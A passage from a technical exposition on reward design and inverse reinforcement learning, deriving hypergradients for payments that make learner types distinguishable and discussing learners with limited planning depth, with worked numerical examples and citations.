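This also means that the derivative depends on the reward only through the policy, so rewards that differ by a shaping term give the teacher the same gradient. Ma and colleagues prove that such rewards have the same optimal payments. A teacher can therefore find those payments even if it has inferred the reward only up to a shaping term.

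*Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration* (Li and Burdick, 2017) had used the same recursion for the observer's task. After each observed action, the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the reward to make that action more likely, which requires the derivative of the action values with respect to the reward. The maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation has no derivative at a tie, so Li and Burdick replaced it with a smooth approximation, either the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, as here, or a $p$-norm.

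General bilevel methods compute the hypergradient differently, by differentiating the condition that the inner problem's gradient is zero. This requires second derivatives and an inner problem that is convex or nearly as well behaved. A learner's planning problem is not convex in its policy, even with an entropy bonus. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, show that differentiating the soft value equation, which has a single solution, avoids both requirements and needs only first derivatives of the reward.

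### From action values to actions

The exponential rule gives

$$\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial Q(s,b)}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tau}\big(\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi(b\mid s)\big),$$

and action values in other states have no direct effect. Combining this with $D_k$,

$$\frac{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}{\partial x_k}=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tau}\Big(D_k(s,a)-\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,D_k(s,b)\Big).$$

A reward makes an action more likely if that action leads to the reward more often than the learner's actions in that state do on average. A reward that the learner will collect equally often whatever it does next has no effect on its next choice.

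At the fork, $D$ is 1 for right and 0 for left, so the probability of going left changes at the rate $-\pi(\text{left})\,\pi(\text{right})/\tau$. With no payment and temperature 1, this rate is $-0.0452$ for type 1 and $-0.1966$ for type 2. Type 2 responds more than four times as strongly because it is closer to indifferent between the two directions.

### From actions to information

Let $\theta$ be any number that the policies depend on, such as one action probability or the payment itself. The derivative of the conditional entropy has two parts:

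$$\frac{\partial H(T\mid Y)}{\partial\theta}=-\sum_{y,i}\frac{\partial P(i,y)}{\partial\theta}\log_2p(i\mid y)-\sum_{y,i}P(i,y)\,\frac{\partial\log_2p(i\mid y)}{\partial\theta}.$$

The second sum is zero. Each of its terms equals $P(y)\,\partial p(i\mid y)/\partial\theta$ divided by $\ln 2$, and the observer's beliefs always add up to one, so their changes cancel. To turn the first sum into an average, we use the score-function identity, $\partial P(y\mid i)=P(y\mid i)\,\partial\ln P(y\mid i)$. Since mutual information is a constant minus $H(T\mid Y)$,

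$$\frac{\partial I(T;Y)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_ip(i)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\mid i}\Big[\log_2p(i\mid y)\;\frac{\partial\ln P(y\mid i)}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

This has the same form as the standard policy gradient, with $\log_2p(i\mid y)$ in place of the return. Following it tends to make each type $i$ more likely to produce observations $y$ for which $p(i\mid y)$ is high.

At the fork with no payment, the observer's beliefs in type 1 after a left and a right turn (0.566 and 0.150) give the sensitivity of the information to type 1's probability of going left: $\tfrac12\log_2(0.566/0.150)=0.958$. For type 2, whose probabilities are the complements, it is $\tfrac12\log_2(0.434/0.850)=-0.485$. Multiplying by the rates above gives the hypergradient:

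$$0.958\times(-0.0452)+(-0.485)\times(-0.1966)=-0.0433+0.0953=0.0520.$$

Mutual information rises by about 0.052 bits per unit of added reward. The added reward makes type 1 go left less reliably, which lowers the information, but type 2's stronger response raises it by about twice as much.

The same derivative also splits according to what changes for the observer:

$$\frac{\partial H(T\mid Y)}{\partial\theta}=\sum_yH(T\mid y)\,\frac{\partial P(y)}{\partial\theta}+\sum_yP(y)\,\frac{\partial H(T\mid y)}{\partial\theta}.$$

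The part with $\partial P(y)$ covers changes in how often the observer sees each observation $y$, and the part with $\partial H(T\mid y)$ covers changes in how uncertain the observer is about $T$ after seeing $y$. At the fork, they contribute $-0.0457$ and $-0.0063$ bits respectively. Most of the benefit comes from seeing right turns more often, since a right turn leaves the observer with less uncertainty.

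In some related problems, the meaning of an observation stays fixed. *Active Perception with Initial-State Uncertainty* (2024) considers an observer that cannot influence a system but chooses which sensors to query. The observer bases its choices only on what it has already seen, so a given record of queries and readings supports the same conclusion under any querying policy. Shi, Han and colleagues prove that only the part of the gradient with $\partial P(y)$ remains. This simplification does not apply to payments, because they change how each type acts.

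### Noisy observations

If the observer sees every move, $\ln P(y\mid i)$ is a sum of log action probabilities, plus terms that don't depend on the policy. If the sensors are noisy, many routes could have produced the same readings, and the observer has to add up their probabilities. Wei and colleagues do this with observable operators, a matrix method from Herbert Jaeger's work on time series.

Let $M_i$ be the matrix whose entry in row $s'$ and column $s$ is the probability that a learner of type $i$ moves from $s$ to $s'$ under its policy. For each possible reading $o$, define

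$$B_o=M_i\,\operatorname{diag}\big(E_i(o\mid s)\big)_{s\in S},$$

where $E_i(o\mid s)$ is the probability of reading $o$ when the learner is in $s$. Each entry of $B_o$ is the probability of producing the reading and then making a particular move. If $\mu_i$ is the distribution of starting states and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones, the whole sequence has probability

$$P(o_0,\dots,o_n\mid i)=\mathbf 1^\top B_{o_n}\cdots B_{o_1}B_{o_0}\,\mu_i.$$

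By the product rule, the derivative is a sum of $n+1$ such products, each with one matrix replaced by its derivative. Only $M_i$ depends on the policy, so $\partial B_o=(\partial M_i)\operatorname{diag}(E_i(o\mid s))$. Changing one type's policy does not affect the probability that another type produces the sequence.

For example, suppose the camera with the 10% error rate is just beyond the fork. The states are the fork, the left path and the right path. The reading at the fork is always blank, and its operator moves a share $\pi(\text{left})$ of the probability to the left path and $\pi(\text{right})$ to the right path. The operator for a reading of "left" then weights the left path by 0.9 and the right path by 0.1. The sequence of a blank reading followed by "left" has probability $0.9\,\pi(\text{left})+0.1\,\pi(\text{right})$, and its derivative is 0.8 times that of $\pi(\text{left})$.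 Substituting this into the entropy gradient gives 0.035 bits per unit paid, compared with 0.052 when the observer sees the turn directly.

It would be wasteful to compute the $n+1$ products separately. Shi, Udupa and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Information-Theoretic Opacity in Markov Decision Processes*, whose aim is to hide a secret from an observer, use a recursion that carries the derivative along with the probability. In the notation here, start from $\alpha=\mu_i$ and $\partial\alpha=0$, and for each reading compute

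$$\partial\alpha\leftarrow(\partial B_o)\,\alpha+B_o\,\partial\alpha,\qquad \alpha\leftarrow B_o\,\alpha.$$

At the end, the entries of $\alpha$ sum to the probability of the sequence, and the entries of $\partial\alpha$ sum to the derivative of that probability. Over a long sequence these numbers can become too small for a computer to represent, so a program has to work with logarithms or rescale $\alpha$ as it goes.

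### Sampling the observations

The exact gradient sums over every possible sequence of readings. If each reading can take 13 values (one of 12 sensors, or none), there are about 138 billion sequences of ten readings. The teacher can instead simulate $N$ sequences $y_1,\dots,y_N$, drawing a type from the prior each time, and use

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial\theta}\approx\frac1N\sum_{m=1}^N\sum_ip(i\mid y_m)\,\log_2p(i\mid y_m)\,\frac{\partial\ln P(y_m\mid i)}{\partial\theta}.$$

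The operators still give the beliefs and derivatives exactly for each sampled sequence, so the only error comes from the choice of sequences.

That error can be large. At the fork with no payment, a sampled left turn contributes 0.163 to the average and a right turn contributes $-0.537$, while the true gradient is 0.052. With 100 samples the standard error is 0.026, half the gradient. Subtracting $\log_2p(i)$ from $\log_2p(i\mid y)$ leaves the expected value unchanged, because the score $\partial\ln P(y\mid i)/\partial\theta$ averages to zero for each type. The subtraction cuts the standard error to 0.008. Without it, reaching that standard error would take about 11 times as many samples.

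Wei and colleagues estimate both parts of the gradient by sampling, one for how often each observation occurs and one for what the observer infers from it. Their printed formula, like the one in the opacity paper by Shi and colleagues, differentiates a base-2 logarithm of $P(y)$ where the score-function identity requires a natural logarithm. This multiplies the part with $\partial P(y)$ by 1.44 and leaves the other unchanged, so it can change the gradient's direction as well as its length. At the fork, the printed formula gives a slope of 0.072 instead of 0.052.

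### The cost of a step

The most direct method solves the equation for $D_k$ once for every payment. Ma and colleagues put the cost of each solution at the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations and suggest allowing payments at only some state-action pairs to keep the total down. For any number of payments $K$ and types $n$, Wei and colleagues give a bound of order

$$K(n|S|)^2|A|^2+(n|S|)^3|A|^2$$

for the payments' effect on the action values. In their larger gridworld, with 100 squares, 4 actions, 5 types and 80 payments, this comes to about 2.3 billion operations per step.

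The hypergradient in Yang and colleagues has a structure that avoids the repeated solutions. The teacher doesn't need to know how each payment affects each action value, only how it affects the score. Let $c_i(s,a)$ be the derivative of the score with respect to $\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$, treating the probabilities as free to vary independently. For each type, solve one system of $|S|$ linear equations for a vector $w_i$:

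$$(I-\gamma P_i^{\pi})^\top w_i=b_i,\qquad b_i(s')=\sum_ac_i(s',a)-\gamma\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,P_i(s'\mid s,a),$$

where $I$ is here the identity matrix and $P_i^\pi$ holds the state-to-state transition probabilities under the policy. The derivative with respect to the payment for $\tilde a$ in $\tilde s$ is then

$$\frac1\tau\sum_i\big(c_i(\tilde s,\tilde a)-\pi_i(\tilde a\mid\tilde s)\,w_i(\tilde s)\big).$$

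The same $w_i$ serves every payment, so the 80 payments in the gridworld need 5 systems of 100 equations instead of 400 separate solutions.

We compute $c_i$ from the observations. For a given sequence $y$, the derivative of $\ln P(y\mid i)$ with respect to $\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$ is the expected number of times that a learner of type $i$ took $a$ in $s$, given the readings. One forward and one backward pass through the sequence give these counts for all states and actions, using on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations per reading. With many samples and long sequences, this can easily take more computation than solving the linear systems. Each step also has to recompute every type's soft-optimal policy, since the payments have changed.

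### A closed form for two types

If the observer sees everything and wants to tell type 1 from type 2, the teacher can maximise the KL divergence. Its gradient has a short formula under the exponential form from Wei and colleagues' decomposition, $P_i(\rho)=\zeta(\rho)\exp(G_i(\rho)/\tau)/Z_i$, for which the divergence is

$$D(P_1\|P_2)=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[G_1-G_2]+\log Z_2-\log Z_1.$$

The shared payment cancels from $G_1-G_2$, leaving the difference between the original returns, $R_1(\rho)-R_2(\rho)$. The payment still affects both normalising constants, and it affects the average by changing which trajectories type 1 follows.

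Let $\phi_k(\rho)$ be the discounted number of times that trajectory $\rho$ collects payment $k$. Differentiating the exponential form gives

$$\frac{\partial\log Z_i}{\partial x_k}=\frac1\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\phi_k],\qquad\frac{\partial P_1(\rho)}{\partial x_k}=\frac{P_1(\rho)}\tau\big(\phi_k(\rho)-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\phi_k]\big),$$

and substituting these into the derivative of the divergence yields Wei and colleagues' result:

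$$\frac{\partial D(P_1\|P_2)}{\partial x_k}=\frac1{\tau^2}\operatorname{Cov}_{P_1}\big(R_1-R_2,\;\phi_k\big)+\frac1\tau\big(\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\phi_k]-\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\phi_k]\big).$$

The covariance is the effect of type 1's response. It is positive if type 1 collects the added reward mostly on trajectories that it values more than type 2 does, since the added reward then makes type 1's most distinctive behaviour more common. The difference in expected visits is the effect of type 2's response. It is positive if type 2 collects the added reward more often than type 1, since the added reward then draws type 2's behaviour further from type 1's.

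At the fork, $R_1-R_2$ is 2 for left and 0 for right, and $\phi$ is 0 for left and 1 for right. With no payment, the covariance is $-2\times0.953\times0.047=-0.090$, and type 2 goes right more often by $0.269-0.047=0.222$. Adding these two terms shows that the divergence rises by about 0.131 nats per unit paid, while the reverse divergence, of type 2 from type 1, rises by 0.172.

Wei and colleagues' formula is already the total gradient, because its covariance term accounts for type 1's response. They call it a partial derivative and describe a total gradient that adds a separate term for that response, but adding one would count the covariance twice and give 0.041 at the fork.

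With random transitions or discounting, where the exponential form no longer fits a soft-optimal learner, the teacher can differentiate the actual policies. Writing $L(\rho)$ for $\log\big(P_1(\rho)/P_2(\rho)\big)$ and $u_i(\rho)$ for $\partial\log P_i(\rho)/\partial x_k$, we get

$$\frac{\partial D(P_1\|P_2)}{\partial x_k}=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}\big[L\,u_1-u_2\big],\qquad u_i(\rho)=\frac1\tau\sum_t\Big(\frac{\partial Q_i(s_t,a_t)}{\partial x_k}-\frac{\partial V_i(s_t)}{\partial x_k}\Big).$$

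Yang and colleagues derive this kind of gradient for any score that is an average over trajectories. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, the derivatives at successive states cancel and $u_i$ becomes $(\phi_k-\mathbb{E}_{P_i}[\phi_k])/\tau$, which recovers the closed form.

### Checking the gradients

We can check a gradient without using its derivation by taking finite differences. We compute the score at payments slightly above and slightly below the current one, then divide the change in score by the gap between the two payments. At the fork, a payment of $-0.1$ means the learner loses 0.1 for going right.

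| Payment for right | Mutual information (bits) | $D(P_1\Vert P_2)$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.0672 | 0.1571 |
| 0 | 0.0723 | 0.1698 |
| 0.1 | 0.0776 | 0.1833 |
| Slope from the outer rows | 0.052 | 0.131 |
| Slope from the formulas | 0.052 | 0.131 |

The check would detect both the wrong logarithm and the doubled covariance. In a problem with many payments, testing a few of them is enough, since each test requires solving for every type's policy twice.

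### Where gradient ascent stops

Gradient ascent moves the payments a small distance along the gradient, replaces any negative payment with zero, and repeats. Ma and colleagues prove that this converges to a stationary point if the step size is at most $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. Yang and colleagues prove that, in their version, the average squared length of the gradient falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

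An example from Ma and colleagues, with a single choice and an ordinary reward for the teacher, shows how poor that point can be. The learner gains 1 from one action and nothing from the other. The teacher gains 1 if the learner takes the worthless action, and every unit of payment offered for it costs the teacher 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher's best payment is zero, but there is a local maximum near 1.21, where the teacher loses 0.32 overall. Gradient ascent with small steps ends at this local maximum if it starts from a payment above about 0.79.

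Low temperatures make the search harder because the learner's response is concentrated in a narrow range of payments. The slope of the mutual information at the fork, in bits per unit paid, shows the effect:

| Temperature | Payment of 0 | Payment of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 1.98 |
| 0.01 | $2\times10^{-42}$ | 19.8 |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 steepens the slope at both payments, because more decisive learners are easier to tell apart. Below 0.5, the slope at a payment of 0 falls towards zero, because type 2 almost never goes right without a payment and a slightly larger offer doesn't change that. At a payment of 1, where type 2 is indifferent, the slope grows in proportion to $1/\tau$. The largest safe step shrinks faster than this slope grows. In Ma and colleagues' example, the curvature of the teacher's score reaches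 $0.096/\tau^2$, which limits the step size to about 0.1 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.001 at a temperature of 0.01.

A vanishing gradient is a particular danger for a teacher that starts from zero payments, as Wei and colleagues' does. Suppose the temperature at the fork is 0.1 and each unit of posted payment costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits. The slope at zero is far below that cost, so gradient ascent stays at zero, even though a payment of 2 would yield 0.999 bits at a cost of 0.2. The teacher can guard against this by starting from several payments, or by first optimising for a learner with a higher temperature and then lowering it in stages to the true value.

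## Learners that plan only a few steps ahead

The gradients derived so far assume that the learner plans over all future rewards, but people and most search programs plan only a limited number of steps ahead. A learner has planning depth $h$ if it adds up the next $h$ rewards and ignores later ones, so at depth 1 it considers only the immediate reward.

### The gradient at a fixed depth

The action values of such a learner build up one level at a time:

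$$Q^1(s,a)=R(s,a),\qquad Q^h(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_b Q^{h-1}(s',b)\big].$$

The learner computes $Q^h$ for its current state, picks an action by the exponential rule, moves, and plans again from the new state. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) study learners of this kind in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their learner randomizes only the action it is about to take, and plans as if it will take the best action at every later step.

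Let $\theta$ be the adjustable parameters of the reward, such as a list of payments. The derivative of a maximum is the derivative of whichever option is largest, so

$$\nabla_\theta Q^1(s,a)=\nabla_\theta R(s,a),\qquad \nabla_\theta Q^h(s,a)=\nabla_\theta R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla_\theta Q^{h-1}(s',b^*)\big],$$

where $b^*$ is the best action in $s'$ with $h-1$ steps left. At a tie the derivative may not exist, but any of the tied actions then gives a valid subgradient. If the learner also expects to choose softly later on, the soft value replaces the maximum, and an average over its exponential policy replaces $b^*$. As $h$ grows, the recursion then becomes the one for full planning.

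Suppose the teacher rewards eating at the end of a corridor, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the learner is already at the end, each unit of reward raises the value of eating by 1 at any planning depth. One square back, each unit raises the value of stepping forward by 0.9 at depth 2 but has no effect at depth 1. Two squares back, it raises that value by 0.81 at depth 3 but has no effect at depth 2.

A reward placed beyond the planning depth therefore has no effect on the learner's current choice, however large it is, and its gradient there is exactly zero. Discounting is different, because a large enough reward can make up for any finite distance. With a limited planning depth, the reward starts to matter only if the learner comes within range of it for some other reason.

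### Why the designer's own reward may not be best

A designer who gives a short-sighted learner the reward that the designer actually cares about may get poor behaviour. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that serves the designer best once the learner has planned with it:

$$\max_\theta\; U(\theta)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}R_O(s_t)\;\Big|\;\text{the learner plans with }R(\cdot\,;\theta)\Big].$$

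Here $R_O$ is the designer's own reward. The bilevel structure is the same as before, except that the outer score is the designer's average reward instead of information about a type.

If the learner has no limits, $R_O$ is already the best reward to give it. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, tested how the benefit of changing the reward depends on planning depth, using a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Besides the reward for eating, the bird could receive a bonus for actions it had not tried recently in its current situation. At depth 0 the bird moved at random and no reward could help. At depth 8 it could always plan its way to the worm, and the bonus added nothing. The gain was largest in between, where a well-chosen bonus sometimes improved performance as much as planning two steps further. A bird that can't plan as far as the worm has no reason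 to prefer one direction, and the bonus makes it search systematically.

The same bonus helped a bird that had no limit on how far ahead it planned but could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's own reward, this bird kept checking the same place and ate about one worm in 100,000 steps, whereas random movement would have found about 600. With the bonus, it ate about 7,450.

### Adjusting the reward while the learner acts

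Sorg tuned those rewards by running many simulations. Policy gradient for reward design (PGRD), the algorithm in the 2010 paper, adjusts the reward during a single run instead. It treats the reward parameters as an indirect way of setting the policy, and at each step it does the following:

1. Plan $h$ steps ahead from the current state, computing the action values and their gradients together.
2. Draw an action from the exponential policy $\mu$, take it, and record the designer's reward $r$.
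3. Update a running trace of recent choices, $z\leftarrow\xi z+\nabla_\theta\log\mu(a\mid s)$, with $\xi$ between 0 and 1.
4. Change the parameters by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,(r z-\lambda\theta)$.

The trace lets a reward give credit to choices made some steps earlier. The small penalty $\lambda$ keeps the parameters from growing without bound. The gradient in step 3 has the same form as for full planning: the gradient of the chosen action's value minus the $\mu$-weighted average of the gradients for all actions, with the difference divided by $\tau$. The 2010 paper omits the weights, and without them the action probabilities would no longer add up to one after a small change. Sorg gives the correct formula. Computing the gradient takes about as much computation as planning, multiplied by the number of parameters.

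Sorg and colleagues prove that PGRD converges if the step sizes $\alpha_t$ have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. The proof also assumes that the long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state and that the algorithm never lands on a tie. PGRD converges to a stable point of an approximate gradient, which is close to the true gradient when $\xi$ is near 1. This point is typically a local optimum, so the learner may still end up with a mediocre reward.

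They tested PGRD in a similar worm-hunting grid where moves go wrong 10% of the time. The worm is never more than six steps away, so a planner of depth 7 always looks far enough ahead to reach it (the 2010 paper counts from zero and calls this depth 6). Averaged over 130 runs, adjusting the reward did not help that planner but improved every shallower one. With a separate adjustable reward for every state and action, all the planners approached the best possible rate of eating. With a more compact reward, based mainly on how recently the bird had visited each place, planners of depth 4 to 6 approached that rate sooner, but the shallowest planners levelled off below it.

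A planner can also go wrong because its model of the world is wrong. When the bird's model left out the walls between the corridors, learning took more than ten times as long, and deeper planners learned more slowly than the depth-1 planner, which doesn't use the model at all. They all reached the best rate eventually. This is possible because a flexible enough reward can produce any exponential policy. For any desired action scores $C(s,a)$, and for a learner that plans without limit, the designer can set

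$$R(s,a)=C(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_b C(s',b)\big],$$

with the expectation taken under the learner's own faulty model, and the learner's action values then equal $C$. A teacher who wants to separate types doesn't have this freedom, because it must make the same payments to all of them.

### Rewards and leaf evaluations

Chess programs deal with limited depth in another way. They search a few moves ahead and then score the positions where the search stops, the leaves of the search tree. With a scoring function $L$, a planner of depth $h$ maximises

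$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^tR_O(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^hL(s_h).$$

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, show that changing the reward can have the same effect as a leaf evaluation $L$. Shaping the reward with $L$ as the potential adds $\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)$ at each step. Over $h$ steps, the discounted sum of these terms is $\gamma^hL(s_h)-L(s_0)$. The first term is the leaf evaluation, and the second is the same for every action. Shaping therefore changes the behaviour of a learner with limited planning depth, although it leaves a full planner's behaviour unchanged.

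A leaf evaluation can't reproduce every preference that a reward can create. Two routes that start in the same state and reach the same leaf after the same number of steps receive the same leaf evaluation, but a reward for a state along one route can give that route a higher total.

This extra freedom does not help if the learner's only defect is limited depth. In that case, scoring each leaf by its true optimal value $V^*$ fully corrects the plan, and so does shaping the reward with $V^*$. Even a depth-1 learner can then find the best action, but someone else must first do the planning needed to find $V^*$.

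General rewards have an advantage when the planner also makes mistakes higher up in the tree. Sorg and colleagues tested this in random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. One planner estimated the outcome of each action from two samples. It did better with learned rewards than with learned leaf evaluations at every depth. With the true $V^*$ at the leaves, it did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, because sampling errors accumulate as the tree gets deeper. Another planner, UCT, builds its tree from simulated trajectories, many of which include poor moves. With learned rewards it came close to optimal behaviour at every depth tested, from 1 to 15, while leaf evaluations helped it less at depth 15 than at depth 5.

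Those comparisons leave out the computing time needed to find a good reward, which the designer could have used for deeper planning. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) includes that time. In a small foraging task, learning a reward for a shallow planner worked better when the learner had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, keeping the designer's reward and planning further ahead worked better. In the board game Othello, learning the reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest search setting, but the learner still played better than a conventional one given equal time.

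### What depth does to an observer

How far ahead a learner plans also determines which parts of its reward can show in its behaviour. Suppose a new fork leads right to an exit and left to a room. In the room, the learner faces the original choice between a path that type 1 values at 3 and type 2 values at 1, and a path with a payment of 2. The new fork offers no reward, the temperature is 1 and there is no discounting. A learner that plans far enough ahead to consider the choice in the room expects to make it by the exponential rule too, rather than taking the better path for certain. It therefore gives the room its soft value, which is $\log(e^3+e^2)=3.31$ for type 1 and $\log(e^1+e^2)=2.31$ for type 2.

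A depth-1 learner of either type sees both options at the fork as worthless, so it enters the room half the time. Both types respond identically to any reward offered at the fork, so the choice there never gives the observer information about the learner's type. If the learner enters, its choice in the room gives the observer 0.160 bits on average, so one visit to the fork yields 0.080 bits. If the teacher also gives a reward of 2 for entering, both types enter with probability 0.881 and the total rises to 0.141 bits.

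| | No payment to enter | Payment of 2 to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 1: type 1 enters | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Depth 1: type 2 enters | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| Depth 1: total information (bits) | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| Depth 2: type 1 enters | 0.965 | 0.995 |
| Depth 2: type 2 enters | 0.910 | 0.987 |
| Depth 2: total information (bits) | 0.159 | 0.160 |

The entry reward brings the learner more often to the room, where its behaviour reveals its type, but doesn't make any single observation more informative. A learner of depth 2 hardly needs this reward, because its planning already takes into account what is in the room. A teacher should therefore consider rewarding short-sighted learners for steps that are uninformative in themselves.

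Limited planning depth can also help the observer. No payment can separate types 1 and 3 when they plan fully. Type 1 gets its reward for turning left, while type 3 gets its reward only on leaving the room behind the turn. At depth 1, type 3's planning from the fork doesn't reach its reward, so it goes left only half the time, compared with 95.3% for type 1. A single visit then yields 0.209 bits, provided the observer knows the learner's depth.

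### Assuming the wrong depth

Suppose a depth-1 learner of type 1 meets the new fork repeatedly, with no added reward for entering, and the observer assumes it is a depth-2 learner like those in the table. Type 2 has less to gain from the room, so the observer treats every exit as evidence for type 2. One exit lowers its belief in type 1 from 0.5 to 0.281, although the exit carries no information about the type. On average, each visit lowers the log-odds of type 1 by 0.441 nats at the fork and raises them by only 0.231 in the room. With enough visits, the observer becomes certain that the learner is type 2.

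A reward of 2 for entering prevents this. The learner exits less often and reaches the room more often, so the average loss at the fork falls to 0.111 and the average gain in the room rises to 0.407. The observer then reaches the right answer even though its model is still wrong.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports large errors of this kind in simulations where the observer assumed ordinary noisy choice but the person was short-sighted. Inference was often much better when the observer assumed the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning a model of the demonstrator's planning from examples did better on average than assuming either optimal or noisy choice.

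Much of the theory models far-sightedness with a discount factor instead of a cut-off. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for most natural models of behaviour, an observer needs exactly the right discount factor to be sure of inferring a reward with the right optimal policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a small error in the discount factor doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. This is because an observer who assumes $\gamma'$ when the true discount factor is $\gamma$ can add the shaping term $\gamma'\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)$ to its inferred reward without affecting the fit. This term equals a shaping term for $\gamma$ plus $(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$, and $\Phi$ can be as large as we like.

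Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, likewise conclude that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the reward. But these are worst-case results. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found no large reward errors from small model errors, with simulated biases or real human demonstrations. An observer who prefers small rewards, or has a short list of types, also rules out the enormous potentials behind the worst cases. The new fork is different because mistaking depth 1 for depth 2 is not a small error there.

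An observer with few demonstrations can do better by assuming a shorter horizon than the learner's true one. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) bounds the loss of an observer who infers a reward from demonstrated actions and then acts on it. As the assumed discount factor rises towards the true one, one part of the bound shrinks, but the other grows because a longer horizon allows more possible policies, which makes it easier to overfit a small sample. Assuming a shorter horizon can therefore help the observer act as the learner would, but it doesn't help to find out how far ahead the learner really plans.

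### Inferring depth and goal together

The observer can treat depth as another unknown. If the learner uses depth $h$ with probability $p(h)$, then

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_hp(h)\,\pi^h(a\mid s;R),$$

and the observer fits $p(h)$ and $R$ to the same behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that this need not be expensive, because a search to depth 20 passes through all the shallower depths on the way.

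They simulated maze-walkers that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. Their method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves in new states. A model that treated mistakes as noise predicted 20%, and two models with fixed depths predicted 5% and 16%. This comparison favours the method, because the walkers searched in exactly the way it assumes. On human chess games the gain was tiny, 44.2% against 43.8% for the best alternative, but the inferred amount of search rose with the players' strength and the time they had. Because the goal in chess is known, these games test only the inference of search effort.

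*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again, so an observer can infer the agent's goal even from a plan that fails.

Learners with different planning depths and goals can behave the same way. A learner that enters the room half the time may be short-sighted, or it may plan fully and expect no reward there. The teacher can tell which by changing the reward inside the room and observing the learner's choices at the fork. A depth-1 learner will still enter half the time, while one that looks further ahead will change how often it enters.

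Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, study how much an observer can learn about a reward from several learners that share it but discount differently. Earlier theorems show that, under a rank condition, two learners are enough to recover the reward up to a constant, but only if the observer knows both discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, then under a similar condition either no reward fits or exactly one does, up to a constant, and it may be the wrong one. In a small test problem with two learners, every pair of discount factors tried had a reward that fitted, and about 40% of those rewards did badly on new tasks. With three learners, in each of three test problems, a reward fitted only with the true discount factors.

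People may also change how far ahead they plan from moment to moment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fits one shared reward, a policy for each of several planning depths, and a rule that weights the depths by situation. The data came from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway.

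| Share of actions predicted | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Depth weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth weights vary by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward inferred | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The inferred depth is harder to interpret than these gains suggest. Each policy includes a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, much like a leaf evaluation in tree search, so distant rewards still have some influence on a shallow policy. On the highway, the inferred change in depth near other cars varied considerably between training runs. Kim and colleagues call the measure a proxy for foresight and propose testing it by putting the same people under time pressure.

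## Rewards that tell the learner more

A designer can help a short-sighted learner by changing its reward to make up for its limited planning. The same approach can help a learner that hasn't finished learning. Reward informativeness measures how much a reward improves the learner's policy at the next update.

### How much one update helps

Devidze and colleagues assume that the teacher has a reward $\bar R$ that defines the task and a target policy $\pi_T$ that does well on it. In each round, the teacher looks at the learner's current policy $\pi_L$ and chooses a reward $R$. The learner then updates its policy using only $R$, so $R$ replaces $\bar R$, whereas a side payment would be added to it.

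The teacher scores the updated policy by $\bar R$. The advantage $A_T(s,a)$ is how much the expected return changes if an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ before following $\pi_T$, instead of following $\pi_T$ from the start. With $\theta$ for the learner's policy parameters and $d_T(s)$ for how often the target policy visits state $s$, the score is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_s d_T(s)\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A_T(s,a).$$

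If $\pi_T$ is optimal, no advantage is positive and the highest possible score is 0.

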